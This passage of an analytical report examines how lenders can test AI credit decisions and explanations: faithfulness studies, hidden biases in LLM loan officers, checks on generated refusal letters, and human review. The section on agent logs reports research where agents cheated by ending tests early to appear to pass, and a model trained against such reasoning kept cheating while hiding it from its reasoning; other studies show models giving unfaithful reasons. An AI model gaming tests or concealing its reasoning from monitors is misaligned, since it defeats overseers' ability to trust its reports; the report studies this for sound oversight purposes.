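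*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has the most encouraging results. It measured how well other models could predict a model's behaviour on altered questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. They evidently contain real information, so a validator can use them to decide what to test. But the results fall far short of showing that the reasons in one customer's letter are true. The paper also found badly misleading explanations even from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

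Banks can't yet get the answer from developers either. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't systematically include such tests in its safety framework reports.

### Tests on loan decisions

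In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on lending, with seven models acting as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. Another language model suggested details that might affect the decisions and wrote two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without. The researchers flagged a detail as an unstated influence if it significantly changed the approval rate and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

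| Detail | Models with an unstated influence | Difference in approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Five of the seven | 1.5 to 2.8 points in favour of women |
| Command of English | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 to 4.8 points in favour of proficient speakers |
| Tone of the application | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B | 3.3 to 4.4 points in favour of formal writing |
| Race or ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B | 2.0 to 6.0 points in favour of minorities |
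| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 points in favour of minority religions |

Two applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one, giving the debt-to-income ratio as the reason, and approved the other on the grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. The reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of all the decisions that flipped when religion changed.

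That percentage somewhat overstates the problem. The size and statistical significance of the effect imply about 350 flips, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. Many were probably due to chance or incidental wording, and leaving religion out of the reasoning for those was correct. But the net effect was about 92 applications, and the reasoning mentioned religion in only about 43 flips. Even if religion changed all 43 of those decisions, more than half of its effect went unmentioned.

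The researchers were also generous in counting a detail as disclosed when the model's reasoning mentioned it only to dismiss it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed details this way on the loan applications. A bank should count such a dismissal as false if changing the detail changes the decision.

These results come from 2025 models and invented applicants. Rewriting an application can change more than the intended detail, and the researchers discarded 42% of the candidate details for that reason. Some unstated influences may be legitimate. The method also misses some influences, as it caught only 85% of the hidden biases that the researchers planted to test it.

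Reading a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is a poor substitute for this kind of test. In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared bias in five models' thinking steps with bias in their answers and found correlations mostly below 0.6.

Asking a model directly how it uses each input doesn't work well either. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models on predicting loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of financial licences. They asked the models whether each input had a positive, negative or neutral effect on the prediction, then measured the effects with Shapley values. The models' answers matched the measured effects for an average of 25% to 57% of inputs, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% for guessing.

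The models tested in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) were weak predictors, so stronger ones might do better. AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged inputs by their names, and suggest replacing names such as "profit" with neutral labels. The paper treats a model's explanation of its own decisions as a claim to check, which seems the right approach for a bank.

### Looking inside the model

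Interpretability researchers study a model's internal calculations. Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England but don't speak for it, tried this on mortgage decisions. They gave 1,500 pairs of applications to Google's Gemma 3 12B. The two applications in each pair differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of white or Black Americans. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.3% and 27.1%, so a test of the decisions alone would have found no bias.

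Inside the model, however, the average difference between the two groups grew through nearly all of its layers of calculation. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added multiples of it partway through the calculation for 32 approved applications with white-sounding names. At 40 times the average difference, almost all the approvals became refusals. Making the opposite change to refused applications with Black-sounding names rarely produced approvals.

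This shows that the model holds information about race that can change its decisions, but not that this information changes them in normal use, since no real application would contain a push 40 times the average. The method's effect also varied by model. It worked best on applications with Black-sounding names in Qwen2.5, and it didn't reliably change decisions in Llama 3.1.

The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, tools meant to break a model's internal activity into features that people can recognise. Even with full access to the model, they found no feature that corresponded to race, so they couldn't identify the part responsible. The information may have been spread over many features.

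For now, a bank can use these methods only as an extra stress test, and only on models whose parameters it can access. It can't use them to find the reasons for a particular refusal. But the results give it reason to retest the decisions whenever it changes the model or its instructions, because equal approval rates under one set of instructions don't show that the model ignores race.

### When the language model only writes the letter

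A lender can avoid much of this trouble by leaving the decision to a credit model and giving the language model a finished list of reasons. The language model needs this list because it can't reliably work out the credit model's reasons itself. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) tested three commercial models on Lending Club loans. The models made one mistake in 3,000 outputs when copying a ranked list of factors. When they had to work out the four main factors from the borrower's details and the predicted risk, they matched 6% to 52% of the credit model's list, depending on the model and the prompt. Picking four of the 24 factors at random would match about 17%.

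Writing a refusal letter is harder for a language model than copying a list of factors. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a study from November, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five language models write letters explaining refusals to 100 applicants from the German Credit dataset. Each model received the applicant's details and the three factors with the largest Shapley values. The table shows how often the letters were correct about the applicant's details, whether each factor counted for or against the applicant, and the order of the factors.

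| Language model | Details | Direction | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 92.7% | 93.0% |
| Mistral Large | 90.0% | 81.0% | 72.3% |
| Ministral 14B | 91.7% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 60.5% | 74.0% |

If 100 letters each give three factors, a model that is 98% accurate on direction will still get about six factors backwards. Across the study's four datasets, which also covered education and employment, 86% of direction errors turned a point in someone's favour into a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common errors "plausible falsehoods". For example, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk in the German data, but GPT-4o mini never described this effect correctly, presumably because having no account sounds like a bad sign.

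Such errors can also affect some groups more than others. GPT-4o mini tended to name the checking account as the main factor even when it wasn't. The checking account was the main factor less often for women, so the letters were right about the main factor for 65% of women and 90% of men.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, describe a worse letter. An applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the credit model put the risk of default at 94%. The language model blamed the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, all of which had lowered the estimate, and didn't mention the size of the loan, which was the main reason. This was one case with a small, old model, so it doesn't give an error rate. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks that would have caught it:

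- **Membership:** every factor in the letter is on the list the lender supplied.
- **Direction:** the letter says correctly whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** the letter names the most important factor.

If a letter fails any of these, the lender sends a standard template instead.

Software can do the checking. In the method described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each factor's rank, direction and value from the text, and a simple program compares them with the original table. Any errors go back to the writing model for correction. The extraction can also go wrong. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 entirely correct. An earlier version, in *How good is my story?* (2024), flagged one of 53 correct texts by mistake and caught all the texts that the researchers had deliberately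 altered. A false alarm does the lender little harm, because the customer gets a template instead. Staff should still read a random sample of the letters that pass, because any missed error reaches the customer.

The lender should also check numbers and claims outside the list of factors, such as the predicted risk, the approval limit and any statement about what would have changed the decision. It should remove any explanation the language model has added, such as "a short history suggests poor planning", because the credit model's output doesn't support it.

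A letter can pass every check and still be unhelpful if the list of reasons is poor. In Pratama and Tseng's data, the lender's internal loan grade already reflected past defaults, so the credit model gave them almost no separate weight. A letter that cited the grade would be faithful to the model, but the applicant wouldn't learn that an old default had lowered the grade.

For a model as small as Ana's, a few template sentences would cover every possible refusal, and a language model would only add risk. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary readers prefer written explanations to raw Shapley values, but that doesn't show they would prefer a language model's explanations to a well-written template.

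### Catching a false letter to Ana

Suppose the lender's language model writes this:

> Thank you for your application, which we have considered carefully. Your credit history is still too short for us to be confident that this loan would be right for you. We would be happy to look at a new application once you have a longer record.

The letter is polite, specific and plausible. If Ana believes it, she will wait a few years, apply again and be refused again, because her risk will still be 22%. She will also have no reason to check the record of her missed payments.

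If a credit model made the decision, the lender can catch the error before sending the letter. The letter passes the direction check because the short history did raise Ana's risk, but it fails the coverage check because it leaves out the missed payments, which have the largest Shapley value. It also fails the removal test because the credit model would still refuse her without the short history.

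If the language model made the decision itself, there are no Shapley values to consult. The tester has to change the application and run it again, several times for each version. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, point out that the mathematical guarantees behind Shapley values assume that the same input always gives the same output, which isn't true of language models. If a model refuses an application nine times in ten, two runs of the unchanged application will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A single flip therefore proves little. Suppose the tester runs each version 20 times and gets these results:

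| Version of Ana's application | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 19 |
| Same facts, reworded | 19 |
| Long credit history | 18 |
| No missed payments | 2 |
| Low debt ratio | 3 |

The reworded version shows that small changes in wording have little effect. A longer history makes almost no difference, while removing the missed payments or the high debt usually reverses the decision, so the letter is false. The tester has to remove the missed payments from the whole file, including any late fees on the bank statements, or the model could still infer them.

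The lender could repeat this for a few hundred refused applicants to estimate how often its stated reasons are wrong. If many are wrong, asking the model to "be accurate" wouldn't be enough. A safer design has the language model extract facts from documents, which staff can check against the originals, and lets a readable credit model make the decision.

### What an agent's log proves

An agent that handled Ana's whole application might leave a log like this:

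| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 10:02 | Opened credit report |
| 10:03 | Opened three months of bank statements |
| 10:04 | Calculated debt ratio |
| 10:05 | Recorded refusal and sent letter |

If the lender's own software recorded these steps, the log is good evidence of what the agent opened, calculated and sent, and in what order. It could show a serious fault, such as a refusal sent before the agent opened the bank statements. An entry the language model wrote itself, such as "income verified", is weaker evidence, so the lender should look for a matching record of the document or the calculation.

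Even a perfect log doesn't show why the agent refused Ana. Its four lines would be the same whether the agent based its refusal on her missed payments, her short history or her surname, because all three are in the credit report.

The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, despite its faults. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on agents that cheated by ending tests early so that they appeared to pass. A monitor that saw only the agents' actions caught 60% of this cheating, while one that also read their reasoning caught 95%. But when the researchers penalised another model in training for reasoning about cheating, it still cheated, though less often, and stopped mentioning the cheating in its reasoning. A bank that trains its own agents should therefore avoid penalising them for what their reasoning reveals.

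To find out what drove the refusal, the lender has to replay the case with one document changed, on a test system that can't send letters. It needs the documents as the agent received them, the instructions, the settings and the same version of the model. If the model comes from a vendor, the contract should specify how long that version will remain available. The tester should compare the agent's steps as well as its decisions, because an agent that sees a clean credit report might not open the bank statements.

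The lender should also hold each refusal until the letter has passed its checks, since a log only helps after the letter has gone out. In the survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft, 42% of banks had no defined "kill switch" for models that cross preset limits.

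## Testing whether people understand and decide better

Even if Ana's lender checks every figure in her letter against the model, Ana might still misread it and conclude that she needs a longer credit history. To find out whether people understand the letter, the lender has to give it to them and see what they do with it. The right measure depends on the recipient.

| Recipient | Task | What to count |
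|---|---|---|
| Ana | Say why the lender refused her, notice a false record and choose a useful next step | The share of readers who manage each one |
| Loan officer | Accept the model's correct outputs and override its wrong ones | Both rates, separately |
| Validator | Find faults that someone has planted in a copy of the model | Faults found, false alarms and time taken |

The loan officer's two rates have to stay separate because a model's high accuracy can hide careless review. If a model is right in 90 cases out of 100, an officer who accepts every output unread is also right 90 times. An officer who corrects six of the ten errors but overturns five correct outputs is right 91 times, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two officers.

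There seem to be no published experiments on validators, but a bank could run its own. It might plant ten faults in a copy of a credit model, such as a branch that lowers the predicted risk for people with more missed payments. If the validator finds six of them, along with three real faults that nobody knew about, the model probably has about five real faults (3 ÷ 0.6), two of them not yet found. This estimate assumes the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

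### The FCA's experiment on consumers

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested explanations of credit decisions on 8,860 UK adults. The researchers asked participants to imagine themselves as the applicant in five decisions. For each one, participants saw the applicant's profile, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. The researchers warned them that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for correct answers.

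Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- **False data.** The algorithm had counted a debt collection account that the applicant's profile showed didn't exist.
- **One factor only.** The algorithm looked only at debt collection accounts and ignored an income of £180,000 and low use of available credit.
- **Missing factor.** The algorithm ignored relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

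Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. A "data list" gave all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants, but not how the algorithm used it. A "factor list" gave only the factors the algorithm considered, with the importance and direction of each. A third kind added sources and averages to the factor list, and a fourth also gave the exact decision rule.

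| Share of participants who | Data list | Factor list | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly, all five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the false data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the one-factor refusal | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the missing-factor refusal | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident about challenging wrong decisions | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

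People who learned more about how the algorithm worked were more confident but worse at judging it. Over 90% of each group accepted the two correct decisions, and the explanation made no significant difference to those results.

These results are fairly reassuring for Ana if her problem is a false record of missed payments, since nearly everyone caught the false data, but worrying if her lender's model uses flawed logic. They also somewhat support rules like Colorado's that call for a full list of the data. But no group saw all the data together with the importance of each factor, so the experiment can't show how well such a list would work alongside a notice of the main reasons.

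The test was easier than real life in some ways, because three in five decisions were wrong and participants knew to look for errors. The two flaws in logic were also partly matters of opinion, since a cautious lender might well refuse a high earner with a recent debt collection account. Those refusals counted as wrong because they didn't match the researchers' own predictions of who would miss a payment. Every group got some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the explanations was better than none.

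### Why more detail can hide an error

Earlier experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, published in 2021 as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had pointed the same way. According to Belton and colleagues, the main lesson was that the more information people saw, the harder they found it to detect a model's mistakes.

The amount of information can explain only part of the FCA's results. The shorter factor list improved people's detection of the false data by about 2 percentage points, but the data list, which contained the most data points, worked best for both flaws in logic.

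Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see an algorithm's logic start checking whether it followed its own rule and stop asking whether the rule makes sense. All participants were given the same profile, so those who didn't challenge the missing-factor refusal could see the £280,000 income. Adding the decision rule to the combined explanation cut the share who challenged the one-factor refusal from 71% to 59%. The researchers acknowledge that their idea is still a hypothesis, because they didn't design the experiment to test it.

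An explanation can also distract people from factors that matter. Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024), in *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, ran a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service. They argue that when a model treats a factor in a way that conflicts with a person's own beliefs, an explanation can make the person focus on that factor and neglect others. A loan officer surprised that Ana's short history counted at all might spend the whole review on it and never check the missed payments.

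The extra confidence people showed in the FCA experiment had some basis. About 84% of those who saw the importance of each factor could name the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw the data list. They had learned something true about how the algorithm decided, which is easy to mistake for knowing whether it decided well.

A lender learns little by asking customers whether a letter was helpful. More than 90% of every group in the FCA experiment said the information was helpful, including the group that missed the most errors. Ratings can also understate how useful an explanation is. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), a loan study with 288 participants, found that people rated counterfactual explanations as less understandable but made more accurate decisions with them.

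### Whether explanations lead people to rely on AI too much

Over-reliance means following an AI system when it is wrong. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured it by having 306 people judge ten loan applications. Participants decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and decided again. The AI was right 70% of the time.

One group got no explanations. Another had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including Shapley values and counterfactuals. Others could get the same explanations through a scripted chat or a chatbot based on GPT-4.

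| Average result | No explanation | Dashboard | Scripted chat | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Minutes spent on the study | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |

The explanations made people more willing to follow the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, and every group would have been more accurate if it had always followed the AI. People with the GPT-4 chatbot took almost three times as long as those with no explanation, and were the worst at identifying which factors influenced the model's predictions. When they first disagreed with the AI and were right, they nearly always switched to its answer. He et al.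 suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do.

Everyone in this study committed to an answer first, which is a common remedy for over-reliance. Even when another version of the scripted chat steered people back to the reasons for their original answer, they kept only 26% of their correct disagreements. The researchers added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan, so that result warrants a little more caution than the others.

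Other experiments have found less harm. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026), people overrode wrong AI advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations improved overall performance, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show they helped people tell good advice from bad.

Cau and Spano's results are the most favourable. Their participants judged eight loan requests with no AI, with AI alone, or with one of four styles of explanation. Counterfactuals increased accuracy overall, and when the AI was right they also increased reliance on it and reduced mental effort. Explanations based on each factor's importance didn't improve accuracy compared with the other conditions. This is a reason to show loan officers counterfactuals such as "she would qualify without the missed payments" as well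 as a bar chart of Shapley values.

### Loan officers at work

Experiments inside lending companies are more encouraging, perhaps because the staff have experience and information that the model lacks. In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) varied how much information loan evaluators had and whether they could see the algorithm's rationale. The evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

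In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that seeing the rationale helped evaluators choose when to disagree with the algorithm, especially when it seemed self-contradictory, but didn't lead them to disagree much more often. For example, an evaluator might grow suspicious if the reason given for refusing someone with above-average earnings was weak income. The overrides reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing risky approvals, although evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

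The amount of information can also matter. *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company, where evaluators given only explanations didn't improve on the machine's decisions. When they also had extensive information about the borrowers, their involvement reduced defaults compared with machine-only decisions. The researchers found that evaluators connected new details with others they had overlooked. This is nearly the opposite of the warning about volume, but these evaluators were doing their usual job and could use the extra information to test the explanation.

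*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines what loan officers add after an AI makes a recommendation. At a Chinese lender to small businesses, a model analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends a decision. A loan officer then interviews the applicant online for about half an hour and decides. On average, the officers increased profits on the loans they approved, though the results varied widely.

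The officers added more when they used information the model didn't have, such as whether the family would support the business or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They added less when the borrower came from the officer's home town, during peak hours and around holidays, and when they asked for hard data the AI had already processed. The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good applicants the officers turned away.

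Incentives affect whether staff look at explanations. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers on real $10,000 loans. When explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. If a bank pays its staff by loan performance and puts explanations behind an optional button, few staff are likely to open them.

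### Can people follow only seven rules?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. This claim is often useful as a warning, but it has little support. They credit it to a 2023 article by Candelon and colleagues, which relies on cognitive load theory, an account of how much mental effort a task requires. An article in INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, makes the same claim in almost the same words and also cites the theory without naming an experiment.

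The number may come from psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on how many separate items people can hold in short-term memory, but a loan officer with a printed scorecard doesn't have to remember the items on it.

Cognitive load is still a problem. In *A Cognitive Load Theory (CLT) Analysis of Machine Learning Explainability, Transparency, Interpretability*, Fox and Fortes Rey describe how people avoid the effort of complicated information by paying attention to the parts that match what they already believe, or by giving up. Readers could do either well before they reach the seventh rule. In the FCA experiment, about one in six people who saw a ranking of the factors couldn't name the top one.

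The number of rules also doesn't show how easy a model is to understand unless we know the task. Explaining one refusal from a tree with a hundred nodes might take only six questions, while a validator has to understand how all the branches fit together. Ana's simple table has one row more than the supposed limit of seven. Until it is tested, that limit is a rule of thumb and a poor basis for a regulation. A lender that wants a limit could show people models with four, eight and sixteen rules, ask them to predict the decision for new applicants, and see where accuracy drops.

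### Human review as a safeguard

Lenders and lawmakers often rely on human review when an explanation fails. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) tested human review with 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to lend to or hire from 12 pairs of applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from an AI that used both.

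The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each grade. Participants were still as likely to follow this AI as the fair one, so human oversight didn't prevent the discrimination even though the explanation had revealed it. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

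Reviewers may also become less effective as models improve. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to stay alert when the AI is usually right, and tests this on 181 recruiters. Overrides can also leave members of protected groups worse off than the model alone would have. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes this risk when a lender rejects a loan that the model would have approved.

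Some of the evidence favours giving people discretion. Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders that used a machine-generated credit score to decide how much trade credit to offer. According to Chen and colleagues, lenders with more freedom to depart from the machine's recommendation reduced their credit risk further. *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, a field experiment on investment advice at a European savings bank, also reports results that run against the fear that bankers would override AI inefficiently. But *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that automated underwriting of car loans produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting.

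Arithmetic explains some of this disagreement. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 and reviewers catch 40% of its errors, roughly the rate in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They correct four decisions, but lose that gain if they also overturn four of the 90 correct ones. If the model is wrong in only two cases out of 100, they correct fewer than one decision on average, so a single mistaken override outweighs their corrections. Reviewing every case therefore makes less sense as the model improves, unless the reviewers have information the model lacks.

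In May 2026, officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, publicly questioned the value of a "human in the loop" and suggested that keeping overall accountability is more important (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). The EU's data protection supervisor had warned a year earlier that adding a human doesn't inherently produce better outcomes, and that firms shouldn't use that person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

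The case for putting accountability first is strong. An officer who reviews Ana's refusal sees one file and can't tell whether the model wrongly refuses everyone like her. An executive who answers for all the refusals can have the model tested for that error, and can change it or switch it off. Having an officer review every case may even weaken accountability, because the firm can blame the officer who clicked "confirm" for a fault that no officer could have seen.

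But holding an executive responsible for 100,000 decisions won't correct Ana's record this week. She needs someone who can look at her evidence and change the result. Reviewers are probably most useful when a customer disputes a fact, as Ana does, or when the model's reasons don't fit the file. The German research institute HIIG similarly considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The accountable executive should also know how well the reviewers perform. One way to find out is to add cases with known errors to their queue, stop those cases before any letter goes out, and count how many errors the reviewers catch.

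### A test plan for Ana's notice

The FCA's Consumer Duty already requires UK firms to test their communications with retail customers where appropriate. A small test of Ana's letter might look like this, with illustrative figures.

The lender recruits 600 adults who resemble its applicants, including people who find official letters difficult, and randomly gives each of them one of two notices. With 300 readers per notice, if 70% of one group and 80% of the other get a task right, the lender has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) starts from the same 80% chance and 5% level, but uses a stricter significance level because it makes three comparisons.

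Half the readers get the full letter, with Ana's estimated risk of 26%, the 15% limit and what would have changed the decision. The other half get a short comparison notice with the same two reasons, the source of the credit record, and how to dispute it or ask for a review. The FCA's results are a reason to compare the two, because the exact limit is a kind of decision rule and might distract people from checking the facts.

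Each reader reviews two refusals, Ana's and a similar one, along with each applicant's own bank records. Both refusals cite missed payments, but in one of them, chosen at random, the missed payments never happened. Readers pass the error task only if they challenge the false record and leave the true one alone, so nobody can pass by challenging everything. The lender doesn't warn readers that there may be a mistake, since Ana wouldn't get a warning either.

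The last task in the table checks whether people read more into an explanation than it supports. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies such misreadings among ordinary people, using explanations of a decision on a credit card limit.

| Task | Pass mark | What the lender changes if readers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give both main reasons for Ana's refusal from memory | 80% | Shorten the notice and move the reasons to the top |
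| Challenge the false record and accept the true one | 80% | Add the date and creditor of each missed payment |
| Choose a step that could have reversed Ana's refusal, such as correcting a false record or reducing debt, over waiting for a longer history | 80% | Replace the percentages with a plain list of steps |
| Recognise that the notice doesn't promise a future loan | 80% | Say that the lender will assess any new application afresh |

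The pass mark for the error task is lower than the share of participants who caught the false data in the FCA experiment (at least 92%), because those participants knew to look for errors. If exactly 80% of 300 readers pass, the true rate is probably between 75% and 85%, so the lender should treat a narrow pass with some caution. The lender should also ask readers how confident they feel, but shouldn't count these answers towards a pass.

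The full letter has to reach all four marks, and its readers have to do at least as well on the error task as readers of the short notice. If readers of the short notice do clearly better on that task, the lender should move the percentages to a second page and test the new version on new readers. An EU lender couldn't delete the explanation of how it used Ana's data, so it would have to improve the wording.

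Repeated failure on the first task could mean that the model is too complex to explain in a letter. Ana's refusal has two main reasons, which most people should be able to remember. If another applicant's refusal depended on six factors that all affected one another, rewriting the letter might never be enough, and the lender would have to look for a simpler model.

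## Should one fixed standard apply to all financial decisions?

Lenders that test their own letters decide what counts as a pass, and those that match their explanations to the stakes decide how high the stakes are. Regulators could remove some of that discretion by setting one standard for everyone. People who call for a fixed standard can mean at least four different things.

| Standard | What it fixes | What it would mean for Ana's lender |
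|---|---|---|
| One depth | How deeply firms explain every system, to everyone | Ana, the validator and the users of a staff chatbot all get, say, a level-3 explanation |
| A floor | The least that firms owe anyone they turn down | Ana gets the specific, true reasons for her refusal, whatever model the lender used |
| A ban | Which models firms may use | The lender has to use a scorecard or another model that people can read |
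| A results test | How well explanations have to work | At least 80% of test readers can say why the lender refused Ana |

Requiring the same depth of explanation for every decision is the easiest of the four options to reject, and the serious disagreement is about the other three. Applying the standard for a capital model to everything would require a bank to review the code of a chatbot that looks up passages in the lending policy. If the chatbot's standard applied everywhere instead, Ana wouldn't learn that her missed payments counted.

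### The case for fixing a standard

A fixed minimum standard for every refusal would give people in the same position the same rights. In the example from PYMNTS, a refused borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained her rental history, so two people refused over the same record of late rent can have different rights for a reason neither of them can see.

A fixed standard would also stop firms from underestimating the stakes of their own decisions. A company that turns someone down sees only its own contract, and it saves money by explaining less. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month. A company that decided how much to explain by the sum involved would have told her almost nothing, but the same poor credit assessment could also have led a lender to refuse her a loan.

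Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An examiner can read a letter and see whether it gives a specific reason. Under a standard that varies with the stakes, the examiner would have to establish how high the stakes were before showing that an explanation was too thin.

The last argument for a fixed standard is that it would let people compare firms. *New Report*, in which the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports announces a study of AI in consumer finance, says that fragmented rules leave companies without a clear standard to build toward and consumers unable to tell responsible uses of AI from reckless ones. The organisation is planning a set of testable criteria. If every lender had to report the share of people who could give the main reasons for a refusal after reading its explanation, a journalist could rank the lenders. That isn't possible while each lender picks its own measure.

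These arguments mostly support a minimum standard or a results test. None of them requires banning complex models, since a lender using a black-box model can still give equal, checkable and comparable letters if it can work out the true reasons for its decisions.

### Better Markets' guaranteed explanation

The guaranteed explanation of every adverse AI credit decision that Better Markets called for in November 2026, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported, would be a floor. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026), from August, gives more detail about what such a guarantee might contain. It proposes an "enforceable explainability floor" for AI used in decisions that the federal laws on credit, housing and credit reporting cover:

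- The system must be able to give specific, accurate and individual reasons for an adverse decision.
- The lender must demonstrate this before it starts using the system.
- The lender can't use the model's complexity as a defence.
- Customers must learn that AI was materially involved, and have a workable way to contest an error.

US law already requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, so the most important addition is a duty to prove in advance that the system can supply them. At present, a refused applicant or an examiner may be the first to discover that a lender can't explain its model. According to Better Markets, CFPB examiners reported in early 2025 that banks' AI scoring models were producing refusals the banks could not explain as the law requires.

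The proposal doesn't set a required level of proof. A lender could run the model on past applications, draft the refusal letters and apply the removal test to the stated reasons. If none of 300 randomly chosen letters failed, the lender could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its letters contained false reasons. A lender that refuses 100,000 people a year could still send almost 1,000 such letters, so a regulator might want a larger sample from the biggest firms.

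Limiting the guarantee to AI would be a mistake. Someone refused by an old scorecard needs reasons just as much, and the limit would give lenders an incentive to argue that their boosted trees are ordinary statistics. The existing US duty covers refusals however the lender made them, and a stronger minimum standard should do the same.

Better Markets asks regulators to bring generative and agentic AI back under the model risk guidance, with expectations tailored to the technology rather than identical for every system. In effect, this would combine a fixed minimum for applicants with flexible rules inside the bank.

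### The case against

Readers need different information, and giving everyone more of it can leave some of them worse off. In the FCA's experiment, people who saw the exact decision rule were the worst at noticing flawed logic. A regulator that dictated the content of every letter could therefore spread one mistake across the whole industry. It would be safer to specify what a reader must be able to find out and let firms test different wordings.

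Fixed rules can also become outdated. An opinion article in American Banker acknowledges that applying the 2011 US guidance rigidly to large language models was slowing careful projects, but criticizes regulators for removing the framework without replacing it. A duty to tell Ana why she was refused stays useful for longer than a duty to use a particular technique, because she will have the same question whichever model is used.

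**Lost accuracy** is mainly an objection to a ban. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes an applicant who has never had a credit card or a bank loan but is paid regularly and pays the rent on time. A traditional credit score gives a lender little information about such a person. A machine-learning model might use a year of bank transactions to calculate average income, how much it varies, how often the account is overdrawn and how much is left each month, then compare these figures with those of past borrowers.

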